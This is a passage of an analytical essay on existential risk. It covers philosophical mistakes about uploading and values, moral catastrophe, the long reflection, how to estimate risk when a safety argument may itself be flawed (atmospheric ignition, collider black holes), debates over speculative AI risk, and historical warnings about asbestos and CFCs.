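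The same arithmetic can also weaken Dai's case, because humanity needs only one of the routes to succeed. Five independent routes with a 25 per cent chance each would give a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. His overall pessimism therefore depends on the same obstacles blocking all five. Competition comes close to doing so, since it penalises anyone who takes time over philosophy. Corrupted values are a less general obstacle, since Dai says that an AI equipped with a solution to metaphilosophy might be able to undo the corruption afterwards.

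There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. A commenter called Shmi described the list as an "argument from lack of imagination". Dai replied that he had never claimed it was complete, and that a long search that finds only difficult approaches is useful evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi accepted that, but gave an example from physics of a difficulty that people bypassed. Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. Others used the approach to build the most precise theory in physics, even though the inconsistency remains. Perhaps people can likewise make AI safe without resolving the philosophy.

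Shmi is right to expect additions to the list, which has already grown from three routes to five. But the physics precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because physicists could ignore the inconsistency while their predictions kept matching measurements, and with uploading there is nothing to measure.

### When people's values go wrong

The people who uploaded themselves wanted the right thing, which was to survive, and were mistaken about how to get it. Dai is at least as worried about mistakes in what people want. Three of the items in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* are of this kind:

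- **Power.** AI could give individuals control over space colonies or vast virtual worlds. This might corrupt their values, or reveal that their values were never very good.
- **Persuasion.** AI systems could manipulate people's values, on purpose or by accident.
- **Status.** Dai thinks that morality is often the product of status games, in which people compete for standing by taking some more or less random part of human values to an extreme. He finds the results frightening.

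These mistakes are harder to correct than ordinary ones because they affect the judgement people would use to correct them. Someone whose values have been corrupted will use those values to decide whether anything is wrong. Shah faced this problem when he suggested that philosophical progress over the past few centuries had improved the world faster than technology had damaged people's values. He immediately conceded that the argument was weak, because people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would say the same.

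Dai also raises the possibility that humanity could influence universes vastly larger than our own. If so, people who plan only for this universe could be neglecting almost everything their choices affect. He allows that such influence may be impossible or not worth having, in which case these people would lose nothing. This is the most speculative of the possible mistakes he lists, and a government could hardly base a policy on it.

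Even without manipulation or status games, our moral sense may be unreliable. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on them. In a thought experiment that Dale and Saad adapt, a man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but he no longer has grounds for it. Natural selection may have acted like the pill, since it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

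If that is right, an AI could cause a moral catastrophe by faithfully carrying out human values. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial and differ in how much error they imply. If our values are only slightly off, an AI that followed them might still produce tolerable results. The arguments also affect the search for better values, because people must judge any replacement by the values they already have.

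### Are we already making a catastrophic mistake?

Williams thinks liberal Western societies are probably guilty of some moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult, and his standard for scale is a million victims a year.

He first argues from history. Almost every known society has oppressed people on irrelevant grounds, fought unnecessary wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. We are unlikely to be the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents' generation clearly did not.

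Our own values could be mistaken even if our ancestors look wrong to us only because values have drifted and each generation judges the past by its own standards. If there are correct answers about slavery or the treatment of animals, two generations that disagree cannot both be right, and we have no special reason to assume that the later one is.

His second argument is that a society can go wrong in very many ways, often in opposite directions. It may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, and fight too many foreign wars or too few. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is equivalent to killing a million people. Now suppose that someone is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic. If the 15 judgements are independent,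 the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that at least one practice is a catastrophe.

The 46 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the possible errors are independent. If they exclude one another, as too much and too little punishment do, the chance that all 15 judgements are right could be as low as 25 per cent. If they share a source and tend to occur together, it could be as high as 95 per cent. Williams mentions only the first possibility, which strengthens his conclusion. But he also thinks that a full list of possible errors would have far more than 15 items, and that some are much more than 5 per cent likely, so his worry still holds if the errors are correlated to a fair degree.

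He addresses his argument to moral realists, who believe that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. He grants that rejecting realism would eliminate all the hidden catastrophes, because there would be no facts about value to be wrong about. MacAskill (2025) disagrees in *Better Futures*, arguing that an antirealist can still fear that the future will not match their own values, or the values they would have after careful reflection, and can translate most talk of the "correct" view into those terms.

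MacAskill seems to be right about anyone who thinks their present opinions could be improved. The escape works only for a simple relativist, who holds that whatever a society now accepts is right for that society. Even the relativist has reason to fear the uploading mistake, since someone who wants to go on living but dies because of a false theory of consciousness has not got what they wanted, whichever theory of ethics is true.

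People eventually abolished Roman slavery and many of the other practices on Williams's list, because someone could still see the victims, argue about them and change the law. His evidence shows that moral mistakes are common. To show that they are an existential risk, we also have to show that people may lose the ability to correct them.

### Would a fairly good future be enough?

MacAskill, a philosopher who works with the research organisation Forethought, gives two illustrative estimates that he says are close to his own views. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century at over 80 per cent. If we survive, he expects the future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve.

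If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best possible, the expected value of the future is S × F. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, that is 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the threats alone, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. MacAskill adds that raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would be worth as much as removing every threat to survival.

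Nobody has measured F, however, and the ratio depends heavily on it. If a surviving civilisation would reach half of the best feasible value, the ratio falls from 36 to 4. At 90 per cent, survival becomes the larger problem. MacAskill also doubts that people know how to improve F, so he concludes only that the two goals have roughly similar priority.

The case for a low F comes mostly from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), which describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with little animal suffering and a restored natural world. The paper then lists philosophical mistakes that the citizens of this utopia could make without noticing, including one about wellbeing. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience, while others think knowledge, friendship and achievement also count. The difference hardly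 matters today, because money, health and education tend to help on either view. It would matter a great deal to a civilisation that could design new minds. If it filled the world with machines in constant bliss, it would achieve nearly everything on the first view but almost nothing on the second, and because the machines would be content either way, their contentment would not reveal the mistake.

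Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work like a product, in which one low factor makes the result low. Their toy model multiplies independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. Most of the pessimism comes from the multiplication, since averaging the five factors instead would give the typical future a value of 0.5. In favour of multiplying, they give the example of a person whose life is excellent except for severe depression, and whose overall wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best life.

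Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by asking which gambles a person should take. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, a coin toss between that future and extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia. Many people would find this appalling, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but they reply that it is hard to construct a plausible theory that avoids it. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a flourishing civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A theory can instead put a ceiling on the good that humanity can do. But if it counts suffering separately, even a tiny proportion of suffering across a huge civilisation can outweigh all the good. They find only a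 narrow group of theories on which a near-best future is easy to reach, and they think those theories have serious problems too.

What Dai means by a good long-term future is ambiguous. A commenter, William_S, suggested that people might easily learn enough philosophy for a "pretty good future", even if they couldn't learn enough for an optimal one. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of such luck, but thought it unwise to rely on it when trying to reduce existential risk. William_S eventually agreed that more philosophical work could save a great deal of value, but denied that a pretty good future was doomed without it.

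Stopping there is sensible. A government could hardly ask living people to give up medicines and wealth because a happy and peaceful civilisation might be only a tenth as good as another.

People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because designers were trying to achieve it. This is encouraging about what effort can do, but aircraft designers could tell when they had failed, and people trying to avoid philosophical mistakes may not be able to.

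### Creating minds that might suffer

People can also make the opposite mistake to the one in the uploading example, and treat conscious beings as if they were not conscious. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings may one day greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own digital beings and use them like any other software, those beings could be far worse off than they need be. If people instead give them full voting rights, digital beings could soon become the majority and control society, which would be a disaster if there is something distinctively important about human values. Since either policy could go badly wrong, we can't choose between them just by being cautious.

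The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed avoiding the choice for now. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears that people could create suffering on an enormous scale before they know how to recognise it. He wanted researchers to refine the ban as they learned more, so it might end early or continue beyond 2050.

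While such a ban holds, nobody can mistreat a digital mind or hand power to a mindless machine by mistake. On most moral views, little is lost if the ban is temporary. A permanent ban would be a much greater loss to someone who believes that many happy digital lives would make the future much better.

The ban's weak point is the word "knowingly". Developers who believe that computers cannot be conscious will not think they are taking any risk, and they are the most likely to create suffering by accident. A regulator would have to decide which theories of consciousness a cautious person should take seriously and apply the ban to any system that might be conscious according to one of them, which would cover far more research.

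### The long reflection

Humanity could put off every irreversible decision until it had settled the major questions of value, instead of banning one kind of research. Dai thinks he got this idea from an interview with MacAskill, but he isn't sure who suggested it first. Dai considers it fairly likely that settling these questions would take at least a hundred years, and unlikely that it would take billions.

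MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general aim he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably face very little existential risk, have room for many moral views, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions carefully. He thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake, and that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like.

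A society does not reflect merely by standing still. Williams rejects doing as little as possible as a way to avoid doing wrong, because people would fail those they ought to help and their children would be as ignorant as they were. He instead favors rapid intellectual progress, with savings to pay for large changes and laws that are easy to revise. One of his examples is a sunset clause, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it.

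The reflection itself could also go wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss out on centuries of improvement, or let their values drift until they were worthless. They might also become so afraid of error that they suppressed the freedom and openness they needed. Power, persuasion and status would still influence people, and for much longer. Another commenter on Dai's post would not seek a final answer and would instead let different communities act on different philosophies, as long as none did anything irreversible. The commenter admits that this could mean giving up an astronomical amount of good.

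All these proposals give people more time before they do something irreversible, and Dai's argument depends most on the claim that people need that time. If they could still correct a philosophical mistake after deploying a technology, evidence that they are probably making one would be a reason for humility and research, but only a weak reason to stop. If the mistake were permanent, a single one like the mistake about uploading would be enough to ruin the future, and it would hardly matter whether five routes or fifty lead to a good future, or whether the best future is ten times better than a pleasant one.

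A reviewer should therefore look for the step that removes the chance of correction. Uploading the last biological humans is such a step, and permanently dividing up the galaxy or creating a digital population too large to govern might be too. A government could forbid each of these and let the rest of the technology continue. Dai's worries about persuasion and competition suggest that AI is different, because it could gradually weaken people's ability to reconsider long before anyone proposed a step that looked irreversible. If so, there may be no later point at which to stop. This is his best reason for stopping AI in particular, and unlike most of his argument, it is partly a testable prediction about human behaviour.

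## Estimate the risk when the analysis may be wrong

Estimates of physical dangers, like the case for uploading, depend on assumptions that could be false, but experts often report only the risk that remains if all their assumptions are true. The risk this leaves out is too small to matter for most hazards, but when the reported risk of ending the world is very small, the omitted risk can be far larger than the reported figure.

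### What a reported risk leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the expert's safety argument is sound. The expert reports P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The people deciding need P(X), the chance of catastrophe whether it is sound or not:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

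Suppose a committee reads a report that puts the risk of an experiment at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the committee allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. It also thinks that a flaw would leave only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. With these figures, which are Ord and colleagues' own,

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

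The total depends almost entirely on the committee's two guesses:

| Reported risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 900 million |

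The total would hardly change if experts made the reported risk a thousand times smaller, but it would become a hundred times larger if the committee made each of its guesses ten times larger. The committee can't determine the risk from the formula, but it can see that a more precise reported figure is of little use until somebody has examined the guesses.

### How to make the two guesses

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 of every 100,000 papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that the figure would be between 100 and 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher, although physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

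It also helps to divide the argument into its theory, model and calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model of the asteroid's path and the bodies that affect it, and do the arithmetic. Any of these can fail. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat, which was a gap in the theory. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

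If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Suppose the committee is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure of the model given the theory, and 99 per cent sure of the calculations. The chance of a flaw somewhere is then about 2 per cent, or twenty times the committee's original guess.

The other guess, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to make. The committee has to estimate it from everything else it knows about the experiment, without relying on the argument. Some flaws would be harmless, such as an error that made a risk of one in 500 million look like one in a billion. Others would remove the only reason for thinking the experiment safe. The guess has to average over both kinds, and retraction rates don't help with this.

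### Does the formula prove too much?

Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Doubt about the analysis lowers an estimate that disaster is nearly certain. It makes little difference to a moderate estimate, which might move from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

A committee needs some reason to think that a particular experiment would be dangerous if the experts had made a mistake. This requirement answers the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so that possibility is no reason to avoid dropping it.

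The formula could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that the committee should have accepted the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still brings the average risk to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

Some doubt will always remain, but a second argument can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that both rely on the same false assumption, the chance that both fail rises to slightly more than 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times as high. A committee should therefore spend more time looking for shared assumptions than counting arguments.

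### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In August 1946 the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report at Los Alamos on whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air. Their main concern was that nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse, until the reaction had crossed the whole atmosphere. They gave three reasons why it would not:

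- **Energy balance.** Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily through the surrounding air. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the report found that these losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".
- **Bomb size.** The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at temperatures of roughly a hundred billion degrees. To heat enough air that much would take a far larger bomb than anyone was considering.
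- **Extra cooling.** Even with a bomb that large, the hot electrons would pass more of their energy to light as it went by, and this would put the reaction out.

The reasons are partly independent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the physicists deliberately assumed a very high reaction rate. If the true rate was even higher, the energy-balance argument might fail, but the limit on bomb size would still hold. The extra cooling depends on how electrons scatter light, which physicists understood much better than nitrogen fusion.

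But all three come from the same people and concern a fairly simple kind of burning. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged that the atmosphere might burn in a more complicated way. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

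The 1946 report came a year after the first atomic bomb test. Physicists had studied the problem before the test, but it isn't clear that they used the same reasoning. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, reportedly put the chance of disaster at about three in a million. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers that figure unjustifiable. It could not have come from the 1946 report, whose ratio of 1.6 between losses and gains is a margin of safety rather than a probability.

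Better evidence came later. Weapon designers found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even deliberately, which is a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on the nitrogen calculation. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked instead what it would take to ignite the Earth. They ruled out igniting the atmosphere, and found that igniting the oceans would require twenty times their actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and an explosion of 20 million megatons.

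Nielsen is glad that physicists got the nitrogen calculation right and the lithium-7 reaction in Castle Bravo wrong, rather than the reverse. Two calculations are too few to give an error rate, and the comparison is a little unfair because the 1946 report deliberately overestimated the danger, while the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately. Still, with one serious error in two famous predictions, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic for thermonuclear physics at that time.

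### The collider reviews

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They had raised similar fears about an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). They worried that it might make strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or that it might push empty space into a lower-energy state in which nothing could live.

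The basic reply is that the Moon and the stars have survived constant strikes by cosmic rays, which often have more energy than any collider can produce. But anything a cosmic ray creates flies onward at great speed, whereas a collider's beams meet head-on and could leave something slow enough to stay in the Earth. Physicists therefore looked for traces that slow strange matter would have left in space, and concluded that the risk from the RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year.

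Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk. The safety case did have a flaw, because it ignored survivorship, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after the RHIC started running. They argued that if such disasters were common, observers would probably live on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, though nobody knew that when the RHIC started.

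These figures are limits, but they are easily misread as estimates. Kent stresses that the evidence for them is consistent with a true risk of zero, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. This reassures us about the first term in the formula but makes the second term more important. Kent also says that inferring a very small limit requires great confidence in the theory behind it.

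For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an analysis in 2008 with three lines of defence against black holes:

1. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes did not evaporate, those that cosmic rays make would be a useful test as long as they kept an electric charge, because the charge would slow them down and trap them inside the Earth. The LHC could be dangerous despite the Earth's survival only if black holes lost their charge quickly, and the same physics that would let them do so probably also makes them evaporate.
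3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or grow quickly. Fast-growing ones would also have destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers can see have survived for a very long time.

Each line of defence matters only if the ones before it fail. The third is the most independent, because it relies on astronomical observations rather than on black holes evaporating. Ord and colleagues praise this structure but don't think the analysis should have settled the question. Suppose people would accept an expected death toll of 1,000 from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the combined argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15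 per cent, and they knew of no good reason to put it that low.

The three defences might deserve more credit than that. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only one time in a million. The risk given a total failure could then be as high as 15 per cent and still meet the same standard. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error common to all three would bring the limit back to about 0.15 per cent. Whether the analysis was good enough therefore depends mostly on how likely the defences are to share an error, and a committee cannot learn this from the conclusion that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

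*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has also spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that such a low figure is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Even if the argument for the figure had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also only one in a million, the total risk would be one in a trillion, or 10²⁸ times the stated figure. That is still a very small risk, so the objection casts doubt on the figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ but doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous.

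### Dangers nobody has thought of

A committee can use the formula only when somebody has identified a danger and argued that it is small. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that a human-made danger nobody has foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That is the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics and more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war.

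Ord bases his estimate on judgement and offers no calculation. He imagines asking scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the human-made ones, including nuclear weapons. People have not slowed down in discovering or creating such risks since then, so he expects more surprises. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

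The thought experiment is good evidence that new dangers will appear, but much weaker evidence of how deadly they will be, because the scientists of 1930 would have been equally surprised by dangers a tenth as deadly. If the next century brings five new dangers and each has a 1 in 150 chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 in 30. If each has a 1 in 1,500 chance, the total is about 1 in 300.

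### Does worry drift towards what nobody can check?

Ord gives his highest figure, 1 in 10, to AI that does not share human values, and says that the case for it is the most speculative of any major risk in his book. The philosopher David Thorstad sees a pattern here that he calls "regression to the inscrutable". In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert quote his complaint that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". He says in the interview that people have examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found each unlikely to kill everyone. He thinks this should have made effective altruists less concerned about existential risks in general, but that they shifted their concern to future AI and biotechnology, where there is little evidence to examine.

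Pierson and Gibert suggest that this may be what careful people should do. If they can show that the well-understood risks are small, any remaining concern must be about the others. Thorstad agrees that any large risk has to come from a source that is hard to evaluate, but he says this is no reason to think a large risk exists. He compares it to checking a book of 50 sentences. If a reader knows that the book contains an error and finds none in the first 49 sentences, they should suspect the last one. But if they had no independent reason to expect an error, finding none in those 49 should make them more confident in the whole book.

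The best reply comes from Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel. People who first hear of a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it about a 10 per cent chance of being real, and would probably become less worried if they could study it properly. They can do this for climate change, using tested models and records of past temperatures. For AI, they have to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems, which may be very unlike future ones. So they stay worried about AI, and Garfinkel accepts that this may mostly reflect how hard it is to analyse. He argues that the worry is still rational, because better evidence would probably be reassuring but might be alarming, and people have to take both possibilities into account until they have that evidence.

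Suppose there are ten suspected dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, and researchers rule out nine. If the dangers are independent, the tenth still has a 10 per cent chance of being real. Nobody has made a mistake, yet all the remaining concern is now about the one danger that nobody could study.

Thorstad can answer that the dangers do have something in common, because the same sort of people raised the alarm about all ten. The nine false alarms are then evidence about the tenth. If the original 10 per cent estimate carried as much weight as a record of one real danger in ten past alarms, adding the nine false alarms makes the record one in nineteen, and the estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. That is still far from negligible. A larger reduction would need a stronger link between the alarms or a lower initial estimate.

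Much of the disagreement is about which estimate to start from. Thorstad notes that most species last for millions of years, and that he can name only one mammal that disease has driven to extinction, a rat that lived on a single island. He would put the total risk this century a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. The record of past extinctions is weaker evidence about engineered pathogens and AI, which no other species has made. Garfinkel says he also starts from a low estimate and needs arguments to raise it, but he thinks it is unclear how anyone should choose the starting point.

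Surveys leave the size of the risk uncertain. Pierson and Gibert mention forecasters with strong track records who put the risk of extinction this century at about 1 in 100, and specialists who put it at about 1 in 20. Thorstad replies that individual answers vary enormously, and that nobody has shown that skill at forecasting the next year or two extends to a century. Averages can also mislead when most of the answers are tiny. If nine people say 1 in a million and the tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, almost entirely because of the tenth person's answer.

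Thorstad is right to object when people raise an estimate because a danger is obscure. His objection is weaker against people who keep their estimate unchanged because they have not been able to learn more. It is especially hard to apply to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, which nobody can investigate and rule out because a danger is no longer unforeseen once someone identifies it.

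### Signs of a bad estimate

A safety case that rests on a single line of argument, especially a long one, is a bad sign. All 30 steps in the strange matter analysis had to hold, so every extra step made failure more likely, whereas the protection against black holes would fail only if all three defences did. A committee can check for this weakness by choosing the assumption it trusts least and asking what would still protect people if that assumption were false.

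An analysis is also more likely to be wrong if nobody outside the project has checked it. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and dividing the assessors into a blue team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. They also suggest testing a model on smaller, more common accidents, if it predicts any. Checking can catch simple mistakes. Kent found errors in how different versions of the strange matter paper stated its probabilities. These may have been misprints, but a committee would have been relying on the printed numbers.

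The easiest sign to spot is that the report gives no figure for the chance that it is wrong. Any such figure would be a guess, but a committee that accepts the reported risk as it stands is also making a guess, namely that the chance of a dangerous flaw is zero. It is better to ask the report's authors and the red team each for a range, and to publish both. In the committee's case, guesses between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 gave total risks from 1 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 900 million, so the committee also needs a rule for deciding what to do when the range is that wide.

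## Compare the case with past warnings about technologies

A committee whose guesses vary this widely can check them against what happened after earlier warnings. This can correct too much fear or too much confidence, provided the committee studies warnings about harms that never occurred as well as warnings that proved right. For each one, it should find out when somebody first gave credible grounds for concern, what people could observe then, what they decided, how long they took to act, and what they learned later. It should keep the later discoveries separate, because a warning that looks obvious today may have been one of many at the time.

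### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged, glass-like particles. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles.

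These reports gave strong grounds for suspicion but no mortality statistics, and Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe how little anyone did to collect them. Murray told a British government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now trying to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to his patient's nine colleagues. By 1918, however, North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

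A British health study found in 1930 that 66 per cent of asbestos workers employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, while nobody employed for less than four years had it. The government introduced dust regulations in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. Meanwhile, researchers showed that asbestos also caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998. Gee and Greenberg, writing soon afterwards, expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

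Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so evidence of harm always concerned dust levels from decades earlier. Manufacturers could reply that conditions had improved since then. Nobody could refute this for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again, so manufacturers could give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy", in which workers in the 1980s cited the healthy old colleagues who came to the factory's annual party as proof that asbestos was safe, overlooking those it had killed.

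Asbestos also saved lives. Theatre fires killed more than 2,000 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos insulation could have prevented many of those deaths. An early ban might have done harm. But the French inspector's report of 1906 included designs for equipment to capture dust at its source, which would have protected workers without giving up the fireproofing. By the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses, and the case for a ban was much stronger. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands.

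The economist John Kay calls asbestos a cruel trick of nature that was not, fundamentally, anyone's fault. That is fair to the people who opened the mines, but much less fair to those who ran the factories after 1930, when a government study had already measured the danger. Nielsen better explains the later delay by saying that the benefits seemed too large and the harms were too easy to contest.

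### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had observed such damage, so the warning depended on chemical theory.

Other scientists were ready to take a threat to ozone seriously. According to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), Paul Crutzen and others had been warning since the early 1970s that nitrogen compounds from human activities could damage ozone. A US government programme studied the problem and reported in 1974 that it might be serious.

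The United States banned CFCs in aerosols within a few years, in 1977 according to the European Environment Agency and in 1978 according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. The European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control CFCs, in 1987, 13 years after the original warning. In 1989 European ministers accepted that production had to end completely.

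A satellite had been measuring ozone since the late 1970s, but the data processing flagged any reading below 180 units as suspect. According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, nobody had recorded a value below 200 before 1983. Using past readings to decide which new ones to believe made an unprecedented change harder to see.

Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credits the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Crutzen argued in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, an ozone hole might have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs does. The damage from CFCs was slow enough for people to respond, though a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone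 would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

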